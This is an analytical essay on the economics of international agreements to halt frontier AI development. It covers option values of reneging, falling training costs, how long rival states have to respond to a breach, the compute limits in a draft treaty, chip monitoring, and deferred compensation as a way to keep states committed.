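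The same formula applies to a state that would need ten years to train the model it wants on the computers it can afford. With chips and methods together improving 4.5-fold each year, it would finish soonest by waiting 22 months and then training for 8, a total of two and a half years. Keeping a promise of restraint for the first 22 months therefore wouldn't delay it.

A less patient government would break the promise sooner and also accept less to sign it. At a discount rate of 20%, with the cost falling 4.5 times a year, the best date to break the promise moves earlier, to year 3.0, and the option to break it is worth $4.9 billion. A leader who expects to lose office soon might discount the future at least that steeply.

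### Foreseen and unforeseen declines

If both sides expect the cost to fall by a factor of 4.5 each year, they can account for that when they negotiate. The forgoing state will ask for at least $8.0 billion, and the paying states will understand why. An expected decline therefore raises the price of restraint without making the bargain unfair.

Suppose instead that both sides expect only chips to improve. They agree on a payment of $5.1 billion, but methods improve as well, so the cost falls by a factor of 4.5 each year. The payment is then $2.9 billion too small. The error in timing is worse. Both sides had expected a breach in year 3.8 to lose the forgoing state $11.3 billion, but the state would gain $9.7 billion. The paying states had prepared for a breach in year 11, so they might have no inspectors or sanctions ready.

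How much this kind of surprise matters depends on which rate the parties started from:

| Yearly fall in cost | Gain turns positive (years) | Best date (years) | Value at signing ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (chips only) | 5.7 | 11.1 | 5.1 |
| 3 times (a plausible rate under a general halt) | 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| 4.5 times | 1.5 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| 15 times (Epoch AI's best guess for methods, plus chips) | 0.9 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
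| 90 times (the highest published average, plus chips) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 9.2 |

Researchers' estimates of how fast methods improve range from 3 times a year to 60 times a year, but across that range the price rises only from $8.0 billion to $9.2 billion. Negotiators can therefore agree on a sum without settling the dispute, though it would be a costly mistake to assume that methods will hardly improve at all. The dispute matters more for the timetable, because the best date moves from almost four years after signing to a year and a half after.

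Honest negotiators would use a range of rates. If both sides thought the 1.5-fold and 4.5-fold declines equally likely, they might agree on the average of the two values, about $6.6 billion, knowing that this sum would be about $1.4 billion too high or too low. They might also agree to revise the sum once they could see how fast the cost was falling.

*K* may be hard to estimate. Pindyck, using nuclear plants of the 1980s as his example, separates two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. One concerns input prices, which change whether or not the investor does anything. The other is technical uncertainty about how much time, effort and material the project needs, which nobody knows until building starts. A forgoing state can follow the price of chips while it keeps its promise, but it can't learn how good its engineers are at training a large model without training one. Small permitted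 projects would give it some idea. The paying states would have to guess, and their estimate of *K* could be wrong by several billion dollars even if everyone acted in good faith.

### When the capability is worth much more or less

The gain can never exceed *B*, which limits how much further declines in cost can add. The fall from $100 billion to $10 billion reduces the loss from reneging by $90 billion. The next tenfold fall adds $9 billion to the gain, and the one after that adds $0.9 billion. A breakthrough in methods in year 5 would therefore barely change this state's incentives, but it could change those of a smaller state. Falling costs keep giving more states a reason to renege long after they have stopped making much difference to the states that already had one. If the capability were worth only $1 billion to another signatory, that state would gain nothing by reneging until the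 cost fell below $1 billion, which takes 3.1 years at the faster rate and 11.4 at the slower one.

At the other extreme, a government might value the capability at $1 trillion, perhaps because it expects a decisive advantage in war. Its gain from breaking the deal would be $900 billion at signing, and would rise by only a ninth even if the cost fell to zero. If such a state hadn't already built frontier AI, something other than the price must have held it back. Perhaps no one would sell it the chips, or it couldn't borrow $100 billion, or its ministers didn't believe the estimate. An agreement with this state depends on those barriers, and the paying states would learn more from watching chip smuggling than from cost curves. Cheaper training still matters if borrowing is the obstacle, because the state may become able to afford the project years after it became worthwhile.

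*B* can also change after signing. Under one-sided restraint, suppose the military value of a fixed capability halves every two years as the leaders advance. If the cost falls by a factor of 4.5 a year, reneging still becomes worthwhile after 2.0 years, but the option to renege is worth $2.1 billion at signing instead of $8.0 billion. If the cost falls by a factor of 1.5 a year, the gain doesn't turn positive for 39 years, by which time almost nothing would be left to gain. If a capability loses value faster than it gets cheaper, breaking the deal to get it never becomes worthwhile unless it was worthwhile at the start.

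The value may also vanish suddenly, for instance if somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant risk of this kind has the same effect as a higher discount rate. In the example, a risk of 15% a year has the same effect as raising *r* from 5% to 20%, which reduces the option's value to $4.9 billion. It also brings the best date forward to year 3.0, because a state that fears losing its chance has less reason to wait. The paying states might like the lower value and overlook the earlier date.

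New uses have the opposite effect. If someone discovers an application that raises *B* from $10 billion to $40 billion, reneging becomes worthwhile after 2.3 years instead of 5.7 under the slower decline. Under one-sided restraint, such discoveries are most likely to come from the paying states, because their companies advertise what the newest models can do. Neither side could have accounted for a use that nobody had thought of, so this is another unforeseen change that leaves the original payment too small. *B* has the least evidence behind it of any quantity in the model, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

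### When another state might go first

The calculation so far assumes that one state decides alone. Under a general halt, several states may be watching the same falling cost, and the first to renege may take most of the benefit. Steg (2015), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, describes the classic treatment of this problem, a 1985 model by Fudenberg and Tirole. In the model, two firms can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time. Each firm saves money by waiting, but the first to adopt earns a temporary monopoly profit and leaves less for the second. Each therefore wants to adopt slightly before the other, and they can end up adopting when both would have preferred to wait.

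The option to renege is worth $8.0 billion to a state acting alone, but it is worth nothing to either of two identical states if only the first to break the halt can gain the $10 billion. If one plans to renege in year 3.8, the other can do better by reneging in year 3.7, and so on back to the moment when the cost first falls to $10 billion. With the cost falling by a factor of 4.5 each year, the halt breaks after 1.5 years, and the winner spends $10 billion to gain $10 billion.

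This could mean that a general halt can be maintained with smaller payments than the one-state calculation suggests. States that expect a breach to start such a race have little to lose by renouncing the option together, so a modest payment might satisfy both if each believes the other will comply. If either doubts it, the halt may fail well before the date the one-state model predicts. A fast response to a breach would help, because in Steg's general version, when the second firm would follow at once, the first gets no advantage from its lead and neither has a reason to hurry. However, other states might not notice a breach in time to follow.

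Pindyck makes a related point about single firms. When a competitor arrives in a market that has room for only one firm, a firm must invest now or never, so the option to wait becomes worthless. The ordinary rule then applies, and a state in the same position should renege as soon as *B* exceeds *K*.

### When building it would be a net harm

*B* might also be negative. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it is negative for a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost every cognitive task. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, and that states are rational, informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating.

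If rivals know that the system would leave them defenceless, they have a reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but Katzke and Futerman think the project would be almost impossible to hide. If the project survives, its owner still has to control a system that can defeat the world's armies. Katzke and Futerman expect that only a very sudden leap in capability could give a decisive advantage, because rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress. Such a leap would also leave the least time to develop methods of control. If control succeeds, whoever runs the system has as much power over their own country as over its enemies, so Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy would survive.

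If they are right, a state that trusted others to hold back wouldn't build superintelligence even if it were free, so the cost of catching up wouldn't affect its decision. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one to abstain. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that abstains alone gets 0. (Their printed table has the last two numbers swapped, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is above one in nine. Inspections could then be far from perfect and still support the agreement.

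That conclusion is very sensitive to the payoffs, and another of their examples shows how restraint can fail. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it abstains there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would build, because 10% is less than 20%. So *B* can be negative when a state trusts its rivals and positive when it doesn't, even if the technology stays the same.

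Falling costs increase the number of states that a government has to trust. Suppose that a government will hold back as long as the chance of someone else building superintelligence stays below 10%, and that each other state able to build it has an independent 3% chance of trying. With three such states, the combined chance is 8.7%. A fourth raises it to 11.5%, so the government now prefers to build. Cheaper development could therefore undermine restraint even among governments that consider the technology dangerous.

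There are other reasons to doubt that fear will take the place of compensation. The argument applies to a decisive military advantage, but a forgoing state may only want a system as good as the best one of two years ago, for its hospitals or intelligence agencies. Even for superintelligence, some leaders won't accept the premises. A government that thinks the risk of losing control is negligible will assign a positive *B*, whatever the true risk. The danger to democracy also won't deter a ruler who expects to be in control. Treating each state as a single rational actor, as the paper does, leaves out this possibility.

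The renounced option can also have value when *B* is negative today. Suppose a state considers the capability too dangerous now but sees a one-in-four chance that researchers will have found a reliable way to control it in five years, which would make the capability worth $10 billion. If the cost falls by a factor of 4.5 each year, the option to build it then is worth about $1.9 billion at signing. The state might accept, without payment, an agreement that lasts only until such a method exists, but still want compensation for a permanent one.

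Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because, with current methods, a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which other states could see from outside. In a footnote, they make the same exceptions as Belfield, for training spread over many sites and for large algorithmic gains.

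## How a restart becomes quicker and harder to detect

When training a model takes less compute, a state that breaks its promise can finish sooner or use fewer chips. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about 19 months to repeat the training of GPT-4. If better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, then two years later the same chips could train an equally good model in about two months, or about 110 chips could do it in 19 months.

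A restarted project that finishes sooner leaves other states less time to respond, and one that uses fewer chips is harder to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power draw. They think intelligence services could probably find centres with 10,000, but that the prospects are unclear at 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a project that takes 100,000 chips at signing takes about 10,000 after two years, 1,000 after four and 100 after a little over six. Newer chips also do the same work with less electricity, which makes a project harder to detect by its power draw.

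The response window is the time other states have to notice a breach, work out how serious it is, and act before it succeeds. The second step could be slow with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way governments count planes or missiles, and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise. Two governments with the same evidence of a secret project might therefore disagree about how close it is to success.

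### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates the response window with a model of two countries that agree to halt frontier development while one of them secretly carries on. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability on a scale from 0, when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning by itself, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The country that is behind (the follower) advances in two ways:

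*follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)*

The follower's own research speeds up with its computing power, and also with its capability, because better models help build the next ones. The second term, diffusion, covers whatever the follower learns from the leader, including by imitation. Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap between them each month, 10.6% in Gan's main example.

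After the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy the closer it gets, so it has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. If own research ran at a constant speed *a* and the gap at the halt were *G*, the formula would be

*catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ*

In the main example, the follower is six months behind, at first gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, and needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six, because it wouldn't slow down near the end. Gan takes the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that offers them as judgements, though the lag is similar to the four to seven months that testers have found for open models on cyber tasks.

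During the halt neither country's capability advances, so the gap between them stays the same. But both countries keep installing chips to run the models they already have, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has the same capability but more chips. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the halt, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. An observer who looked only at the two countries' best models would not see that the catch-up time had shortened.

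### How much monitoring both sides will accept

Gan then asks when both countries would prefer to keep such an agreement. Each receives a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances secretly and the other never responds, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Inspectors detect a continuing breach at an average rate of *m* times a month, so the probability that they catch it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they catch it, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheating country gets the racing payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2.

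With these payoffs, cheating is no better than complying if the chance of detection within the window is at least 32%. That requires

*m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w*

A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, which lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from cooperating and racing. Monitoring can be intensive enough and stay within that limit only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

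| Months into the halt | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Remaining gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

After month 18.9, inspectors could still deter a breach, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.4 months is enough and cooperation is possible through month 31.8. That later date is set by the length of the halt, not the expense of monitoring. The halt in the example lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a secret project could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the window must be at least 13.8 months. It is shorter than that even on the first day, so the agreement never starts.

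Slow decisions also shorten cooperation. If the leader takes one month to restart after discovering a breach, cooperation lasts until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9.

A detection chance of 32% is also a low standard, because a breach would still succeed about two times in three. Gan's rule ensures only that a rational government wouldn't attempt one. To hold the chance of a successful breach to 10% on the first day, a more cautious government would need six times as much monitoring by the same formula. That would cost 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from cooperating.

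### What the dates depend on

Gan says that the values behind the payoffs are not based on evidence, and other choices give very different dates. In the scenario used for the model's other numbers, a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments believed that, a leader that discovered a breach in the first months would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter a breach. After six months of safety research, a race seems survivable enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but governments gain so little from cooperating that they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

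The dates also depend on there being a clear leader. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the standard cost no agreement is possible. The leader might also cheat. Gan gives the other country a fixed 12 months to respond, but if this time also shrinks as the leader adds chips, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

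The growth rate of computing power is also uncertain. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If it doubles only once a year, the window stays above 6.9 months for about three years, by a rough calculation from Gan's parameters. The slower rate may be more realistic during a halt, which would reduce demand for chips. But better training methods, which the model leaves out, could offset it. If they halve the compute needed each year, and if that has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, then together with a yearly doubling of chips they give the fourfold annual growth that Gan assumes for chips alone. Cooperation would then end near month 19 again.

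A successful breach would probably also be less valuable than the model assumes. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the halted leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and reaches the top of the capability scale first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has no one to copy, and its own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's speed. The payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is worth having, for example because a country could use it for a cyberattack before the leader recovered. If only the final winner benefited, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

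The model covers a halt between two countries that pay each other nothing, so it can't be used to estimate how much compensation would prolong an agreement. It fits less well when states that are still developing AI pay another state to forgo it. The paying states have nothing to restart, and a secret project is unlikely to overtake them. They would have to respond with an embargo, sanctions or better defences before the state being paid reached some fixed level of capability that worries them. The time they have to do so shrinks for the same reasons as in a mutual halt.

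These doubts don't change the direction of the result. As long as computing power grows and the frontier doesn't advance, a later breach takes less time. In the model, a longer lead or cheaper inspections delay the agreement's failure but can't prevent it.

### Why a compute limit has to keep falling

Negotiators could try to keep the window open by limiting computing power itself. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted an agreement of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would prevent the development of superintelligence until researchers knew how to do it safely, possibly for decades. People could go on using existing models. The main limits are:

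| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared facility open to inspectors |

The last rule supports the others because a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring would take inconveniently long to break the ban. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, even using fast 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed.

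The ban starts well below the frontier. GPT-4 took 20 times as much compute as it allows, and DeepSeek-V3 about three times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly to leave room for better methods. To keep the best permitted model at the same capability, the coalition would have to lower the limit as fast as methods improved:

*limit after t years = 10²⁴ ÷ mᵗ*

Here *m* is the yearly gain from methods. If the gain is threefold, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, the limit would be about 4×10²¹ FLOP after five years. The current draft does not require approval for runs of that size.

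Lowering the number would also do little good if someone could run the training on unmonitored chips. The next table shows how long 16 H100s would take to train a model that matches the best one the agreement permitted when it began.

| Years after signing | Methods improve 2 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 8 months | 10 weeks |
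| 2 | 6 months | 12 weeks | 7 days |
| 3 | 3 months | 27 days | 18 hours |
| 5 | 23 days | 3 days | 10 minutes |

To keep the original two years, the coalition would have to shrink the largest group of chips it leaves unmonitored at the same rate. If that rate were threefold a year, the limit would fall to a single H100 after two and a half years.

The agreement would fail when the same small group of chips could train a dangerous model. Being able to train a model at the original limit wouldn't be enough, because Scher and colleagues don't fear a model of that size. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes. Suppose it would need 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods known at signing. Sixteen H100s could then train one in two years once methods had improved a thousandfold. That improvement would take 3 years at a tenfold yearly gain, 6.3 years at threefold and 10 years at twofold. If research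 slowed to a gain of 1.3 times a year, it would take 26 years. Small groups of chips may gain less than these rates suggest, since some improvements help only in large training runs.

### When small clusters are enough

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, distinguishes two ways better methods can defeat a limit on training. First, developers in monitored data centres might build dangerous models without exceeding the limit, which governments can correct by lowering it. Second, small, unmonitored clusters might become powerful enough to build such models, and lowering the limit wouldn't fix this because nobody could check compliance. Barnett expects control through computing power to become infeasible at some point if methods keep improving, for instance once a single consumer graphics chip can train a dangerous model. Barnett also helped write the MIRI draft, so the two works aren't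 independent, but the weakness is stated openly in both.

A government may have lost control before then, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett cites estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. If a company builds a dangerous model before the agreement begins, a limit on training comes too late. The company cannot reliably prove that it deleted every copy of the model, since ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

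Existing models also give a secret project a head start, which is why the draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The chip time DeepSeek reported for turning V3's base model into R1 comes to about 2×10²³ FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. The true number was probably lower, because chips work less efficiently while a model is generating answers. R1 would therefore have been close to the limit, and a project with better methods could produce something similar while staying below it.

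Barnett doubts that governments would recognise the point of no return, because they don't know which capabilities a new model will have or how many untracked chips would be too many. Widely distributed chips are hard to collect, and nobody can withdraw a published training method. Barnett therefore recommends acting early. This is reasonable for tracking chips, which is a small burden compared with a halt. It is a weaker argument for beginning the halt early, because in Gan's model time is counted from the start of the halt.

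### Lower limits and restrictions on research

The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body immediately change the compute limits, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters and the list of restricted research if waiting would be dangerous. This avoids a renegotiation each time methods improve, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Technical staff could react quickly to a breakthrough, but either country could use its veto to restore the old limits a month later if it wanted what the breakthrough made possible.

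Each reduction in the limit also brings more people under inspection. Few individuals own 16 H100s, but universities and small companies often need a handful of chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might eventually have to fall to 8. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. If methods keep improving, lower limits gain a few years at most.

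The draft therefore also restricts research. The restrictions cover ways of making general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. States would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

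Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and think that only hundreds are critical to building the best models. But about 70,000 people attend the top conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban would probably end open publication and most company research, which would slow progress a great deal. It would have less effect on a few government scientists working in secret, since many useful innovations take only a handful of chips to develop. Barnett notes that a state may refuse to let inspectors into classified laboratories even if it has nothing to hide, which leaves its rivals unsure whether it is complying.

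Two developments could make the ban fail quickly. One is another advance like the Transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A sudden advance like that would give governments less time than steady progress does to see that an agreement is weakening. The other is AI that can do AI research, because governments would then learn much less from interviewing human scientists. The more automated research already is when an agreement starts, the less a ban on human research will achieve.

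Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their precedents for doing so include a 1946 American law that made nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone produced it, and a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. AI research has far more civilian uses than weapons design, so a ban would be more expensive and affect many more people. It would also give governments a reason to watch scientists who had done nothing wrong. Restricting only the compute needed to train general-purpose models would be easier to defend, but inspectors would have to argue about borderline cases.

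### Fewer new chips and cheaper inspections

Limiting chip production would give an agreement more time by slowing the growth of installed computing power. The MIRI draft allows the governing council to cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that companies can replace old chips and expand a little but no state can build up a large stock. If installed computing power stopped growing altogether while better methods still halved the required compute every year, an agreement would have about three years instead of 19 months or less, according to a rough calculation from Gan's parameters.

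Chip factories are easier to monitor than chips already sold. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would both have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, even to other members. The rules for equipment are stricter than those for chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can supply a country long after it has left the agreement. Taiwan's diplomatic status would complicate this, although Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

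A cap would hurt everyone who uses AI. Hospitals, companies and schools would compete for a nearly fixed supply of computing power, and fewer people could benefit from the models the agreement allows. Some of the states asked to forgo frontier AI would also be waiting for computing power as part of their compensation. A more drastic version would decommission existing chips and the industry that makes them. A state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues reject this version because it would also destroy the benefits of present-day AI.

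Cheaper inspections would also help by making deterrence less expensive. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last in a series of reports on controlling AI chips, proposes attaching a security processor to each chip that could confirm to outsiders what the chip had been doing. Distrustful countries could each supply their own processor and require the outputs to match. Inspectors would also take finished devices apart to look for tampering. If they tested one in every thousand devices at random, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

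On-chip monitoring isn't ready. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that making it secure enough will take two to five years, and until then they would rely on inspectors in the data centres or on switching the chips off. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain outside the system, but they don't think this would matter much, because the most powerful models need far more chips. That is true at the start of an agreement but becomes less true as methods improve. On-chip monitoring could halve the cost of watching large data centres without making small secret projects any easier to find.

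Money may not be the main obstacle to inspection. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring takes, but mentions an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can endanger a state. An inspector who can confirm that a military data centre isn't training a model may also learn where it is and what it does. The MIRI draft requires access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the whole council agrees to the inspection. While the council has only two member countries, either can block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services or treat the refusal as evidence of a breach.

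Another remedy is to make the agreement more valuable. In Gan's model, a verified commitment by both countries to do the same amount of safety research lowers the risk they run while complying, which makes cooperation more attractive and cheating less so. The window needed falls from 6.9 to 5.4 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. This helps only if governments care about the risk.

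### Whether a delay is worth having

This supports a serious objection to agreements on restraint, which is that better methods and more chips will eventually defeat them. A regime that restricts only large training runs will fail once small runs can produce the same capabilities. The remedies delay this, but they grow more intrusive every year, and the most effective one requires governments to suppress research worldwide. Critics can reasonably ask whether such a system is worth building if it can't last.

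The usual reply is that a halt doesn't have to last forever. Scher and colleagues want a long one, but they accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. In one of Gan's simulated scenarios, a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. A joint one-year halt with continued safety research lowers the chance to 27%, and a two-year halt lowers it to 7%. These figures assume that safety research works and that the danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the capability scale. If the slower country's programme remains dangerous until it also gets there, a two-year halt still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race.

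A delay can be valuable even to someone who doubts such numbers. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with a rival ahead, with a war, or with humanity losing control of AI. Governments could use a few years without a race to build defences and learn how to verify each other's claims. But the delay is worth much less if they use it mainly to collect chips.

The end of a halt could also be more dangerous than its beginning, because unused capacity builds up during the pause. In Gan's model, a leader running at full speed from the start needs 18 months to cross the whole capability scale. After a three-year halt, it has much more computing power and needs only 3.6 months. If an agreement collapses early, the countries restart in a hurry, and much of the safety research that was supposed to justify the delay may still be unfinished.

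Limiting chip production is useful even if the halt eventually fails, because it slows the restart. Negotiators could also schedule the halt to end before they expect the response window to become too short, with a gradual restart under inspection and an option to renew the halt if monitoring has improved. In Gan's main example, the end date would have to fall within the first 19 months of a five-year halt.

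## Why a one-off payment does not hold and what payment over time changes

In the example where the catch-up cost falls by a factor of 4.5 each year, a state that forgoes a capability worth $10 billion gives up an option worth $8.0 billion at signing. If the paying states hand over $8.0 billion that day, they pay a fair price. But by year 3.8 the state could develop the capability for $0.32 billion, about 1/25 of the payment, and gain $9.7 billion. Because it has already been paid in full, it would forfeit no money by breaking the agreement.

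A larger payment wouldn't help. If the state had received $80 billion, it would still keep all of it after reneging, so it would make the same choice in year 3.8. The payment wouldn't have bought the first 3.8 years of restraint either, because a self-interested state would have waited that long anyway for the cost to fall.

### The cheapest payments that keep the promise

With continuing compensation, a state that reneges loses every payment still to come. The smallest payment *p* that keeps it in the agreement has to cover what it loses by waiting a little longer, which is the interest on the gain it could already have, less the saving from a cheaper project:

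*p(t) = r(B − K(t)) − gK(t) = rB − (r + g)K(t)*

At a 5% discount rate, the formula gives a negative number until year 3.8. Until then, the paying states owe nothing, because the falling cost is enough reason to wait.

| Years after signing | Payment ($ billion a year) | Gain from reneging ($ billion) | Value of the payments still to come ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −90.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.1 | 8.8 |
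| 3.8 | 0 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

From year 3.8 on, the remaining payments are worth exactly as much as reneging, so paying slightly more would make compliance the better choice. Together, the payments are worth $8.0 billion at signing, the same as the one-off payment that failed. If chips are the only thing that improves and the cost falls by a factor of 1.5 a year, payments start in year 11.1, reach $0.15 billion a year in year 12, and are worth $5.1 billion at signing.

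Paying earlier raises the total cost to the paying states. If they pay $4.0 billion at signing, the remaining payments must still be worth $9.7 billion in year 3.8, so the deal costs $12.0 billion instead of $8.0 billion. The paying states can pay later, because a state that is owed more has more to lose. But if they paid nothing until year 10, they would owe $13.2 billion by then and would be more tempted to default.

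A government may find it hard to defend an agreement that brings in no money for almost four years. A payment at signing could still make sense as a way to get a parliament to ratify the treaty, provided the paying states don't count on it to give the recipient a reason to comply later.

### What the schedule assumes

The schedule assumes that the paying states notice a breach at once and then stop paying, and that the other side believes their promise to keep paying if there is no breach. It also assumes that both sides know *B* and the rate at which *K* falls, and discount the future equally.

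A delay in detecting a breach raises the required payment only slightly. If a breach goes unnoticed for a year, the state collects one more year of payments, and the long-run payment has to rise from $0.50 billion to $0.53 billion a year. The payment has to rise much more if a breach might never be detected. If inspectors have an even chance of finding it, the state expects to lose only half of the payments, so the paying states have to double them to $1.0 billion a year. Slow detection could also raise *B*, since *B* allows for the chance that other states stop the project midway.

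The deal can become extremely expensive if the forgoing state is less patient than the states paying it. If the forgoing state discounts the future at 20%, its option is worth only $4.9 billion at signing. But the long-run payment is *rB*, which rises to $2.0 billion a year because the state puts little weight on later money. For paying states that discount at 5%, that stream costs about $33 billion, over three times what the capability is worth to the forgoing state. They would pay this only if a breach would cost them more. The leaders who most need continuing compensation to keep to the deal may therefore be the most expensive to compensate.

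### Why rewards move to later dates

Political scientists call this difficulty a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Some peaceful division would therefore leave both better off, but no higher authority can make them keep to it. In one version, a weak but rising state promises its rival a continuing share of the benefits, but would rather keep that share for itself once it is stronger. If power shifts far and fast enough, Powell argues, the rising state is certain to want to renege, so its rival uses its strength while it still has it. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, gives a general condition under which large, rapid shifts in power make every outcome wasteful, and applies it to revolutions, public debt and civil wars as well.

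Both sides of an agreement on frontier AI can become more able to break it over time. The state that agrees not to pursue frontier AI gains this ability as the cost of reaching a given capability falls. If only that state holds back, the states paying it also grow stronger, because they alone advance the frontier. A state with a good chance of matching them today may prefer to race now if it expects them to stop paying once it has fallen behind.

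Economists have studied how partners can keep such promises without a court. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) gives a general account and credits earlier work by Thomas and Worrall, who found that an employer would usually defer part of a worker's pay when neither side could enforce the contract. They later modelled a foreign company investing in a country whose government could seize the investment. In that model, the rewards shift towards the government over time because it is the party that could break the deal.

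In Ray's main example, an employer pays a worker who could take the wage and then do no work. If the employer expects to profit in later periods, it can pay the worker less today and promise a correspondingly higher wage later. The worker then has more to lose by shirking, so the employer can ask for more work today, and both can share the extra output. They can repeat this as long as the employer has future profit left to promise. An efficient contract therefore ends in a stage where the worker receives the whole surplus. Before that, the worker gets little more than the minimum, while the hours of work increase.

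In Ray's model, pay moves to later dates even though the worker's reward for breaking the deal is assumed not to rise with time. In the AI example that reward rises every year, which is a separate reason to pay late. Ray also assumes that the employer must honour the current period's terms but can leave before the next period. For AI, this means the payments still to come can never exceed what the paying states expect to gain from continued restraint. The $10 billion they eventually owe is safe only if they would lose at least that much from a breach.

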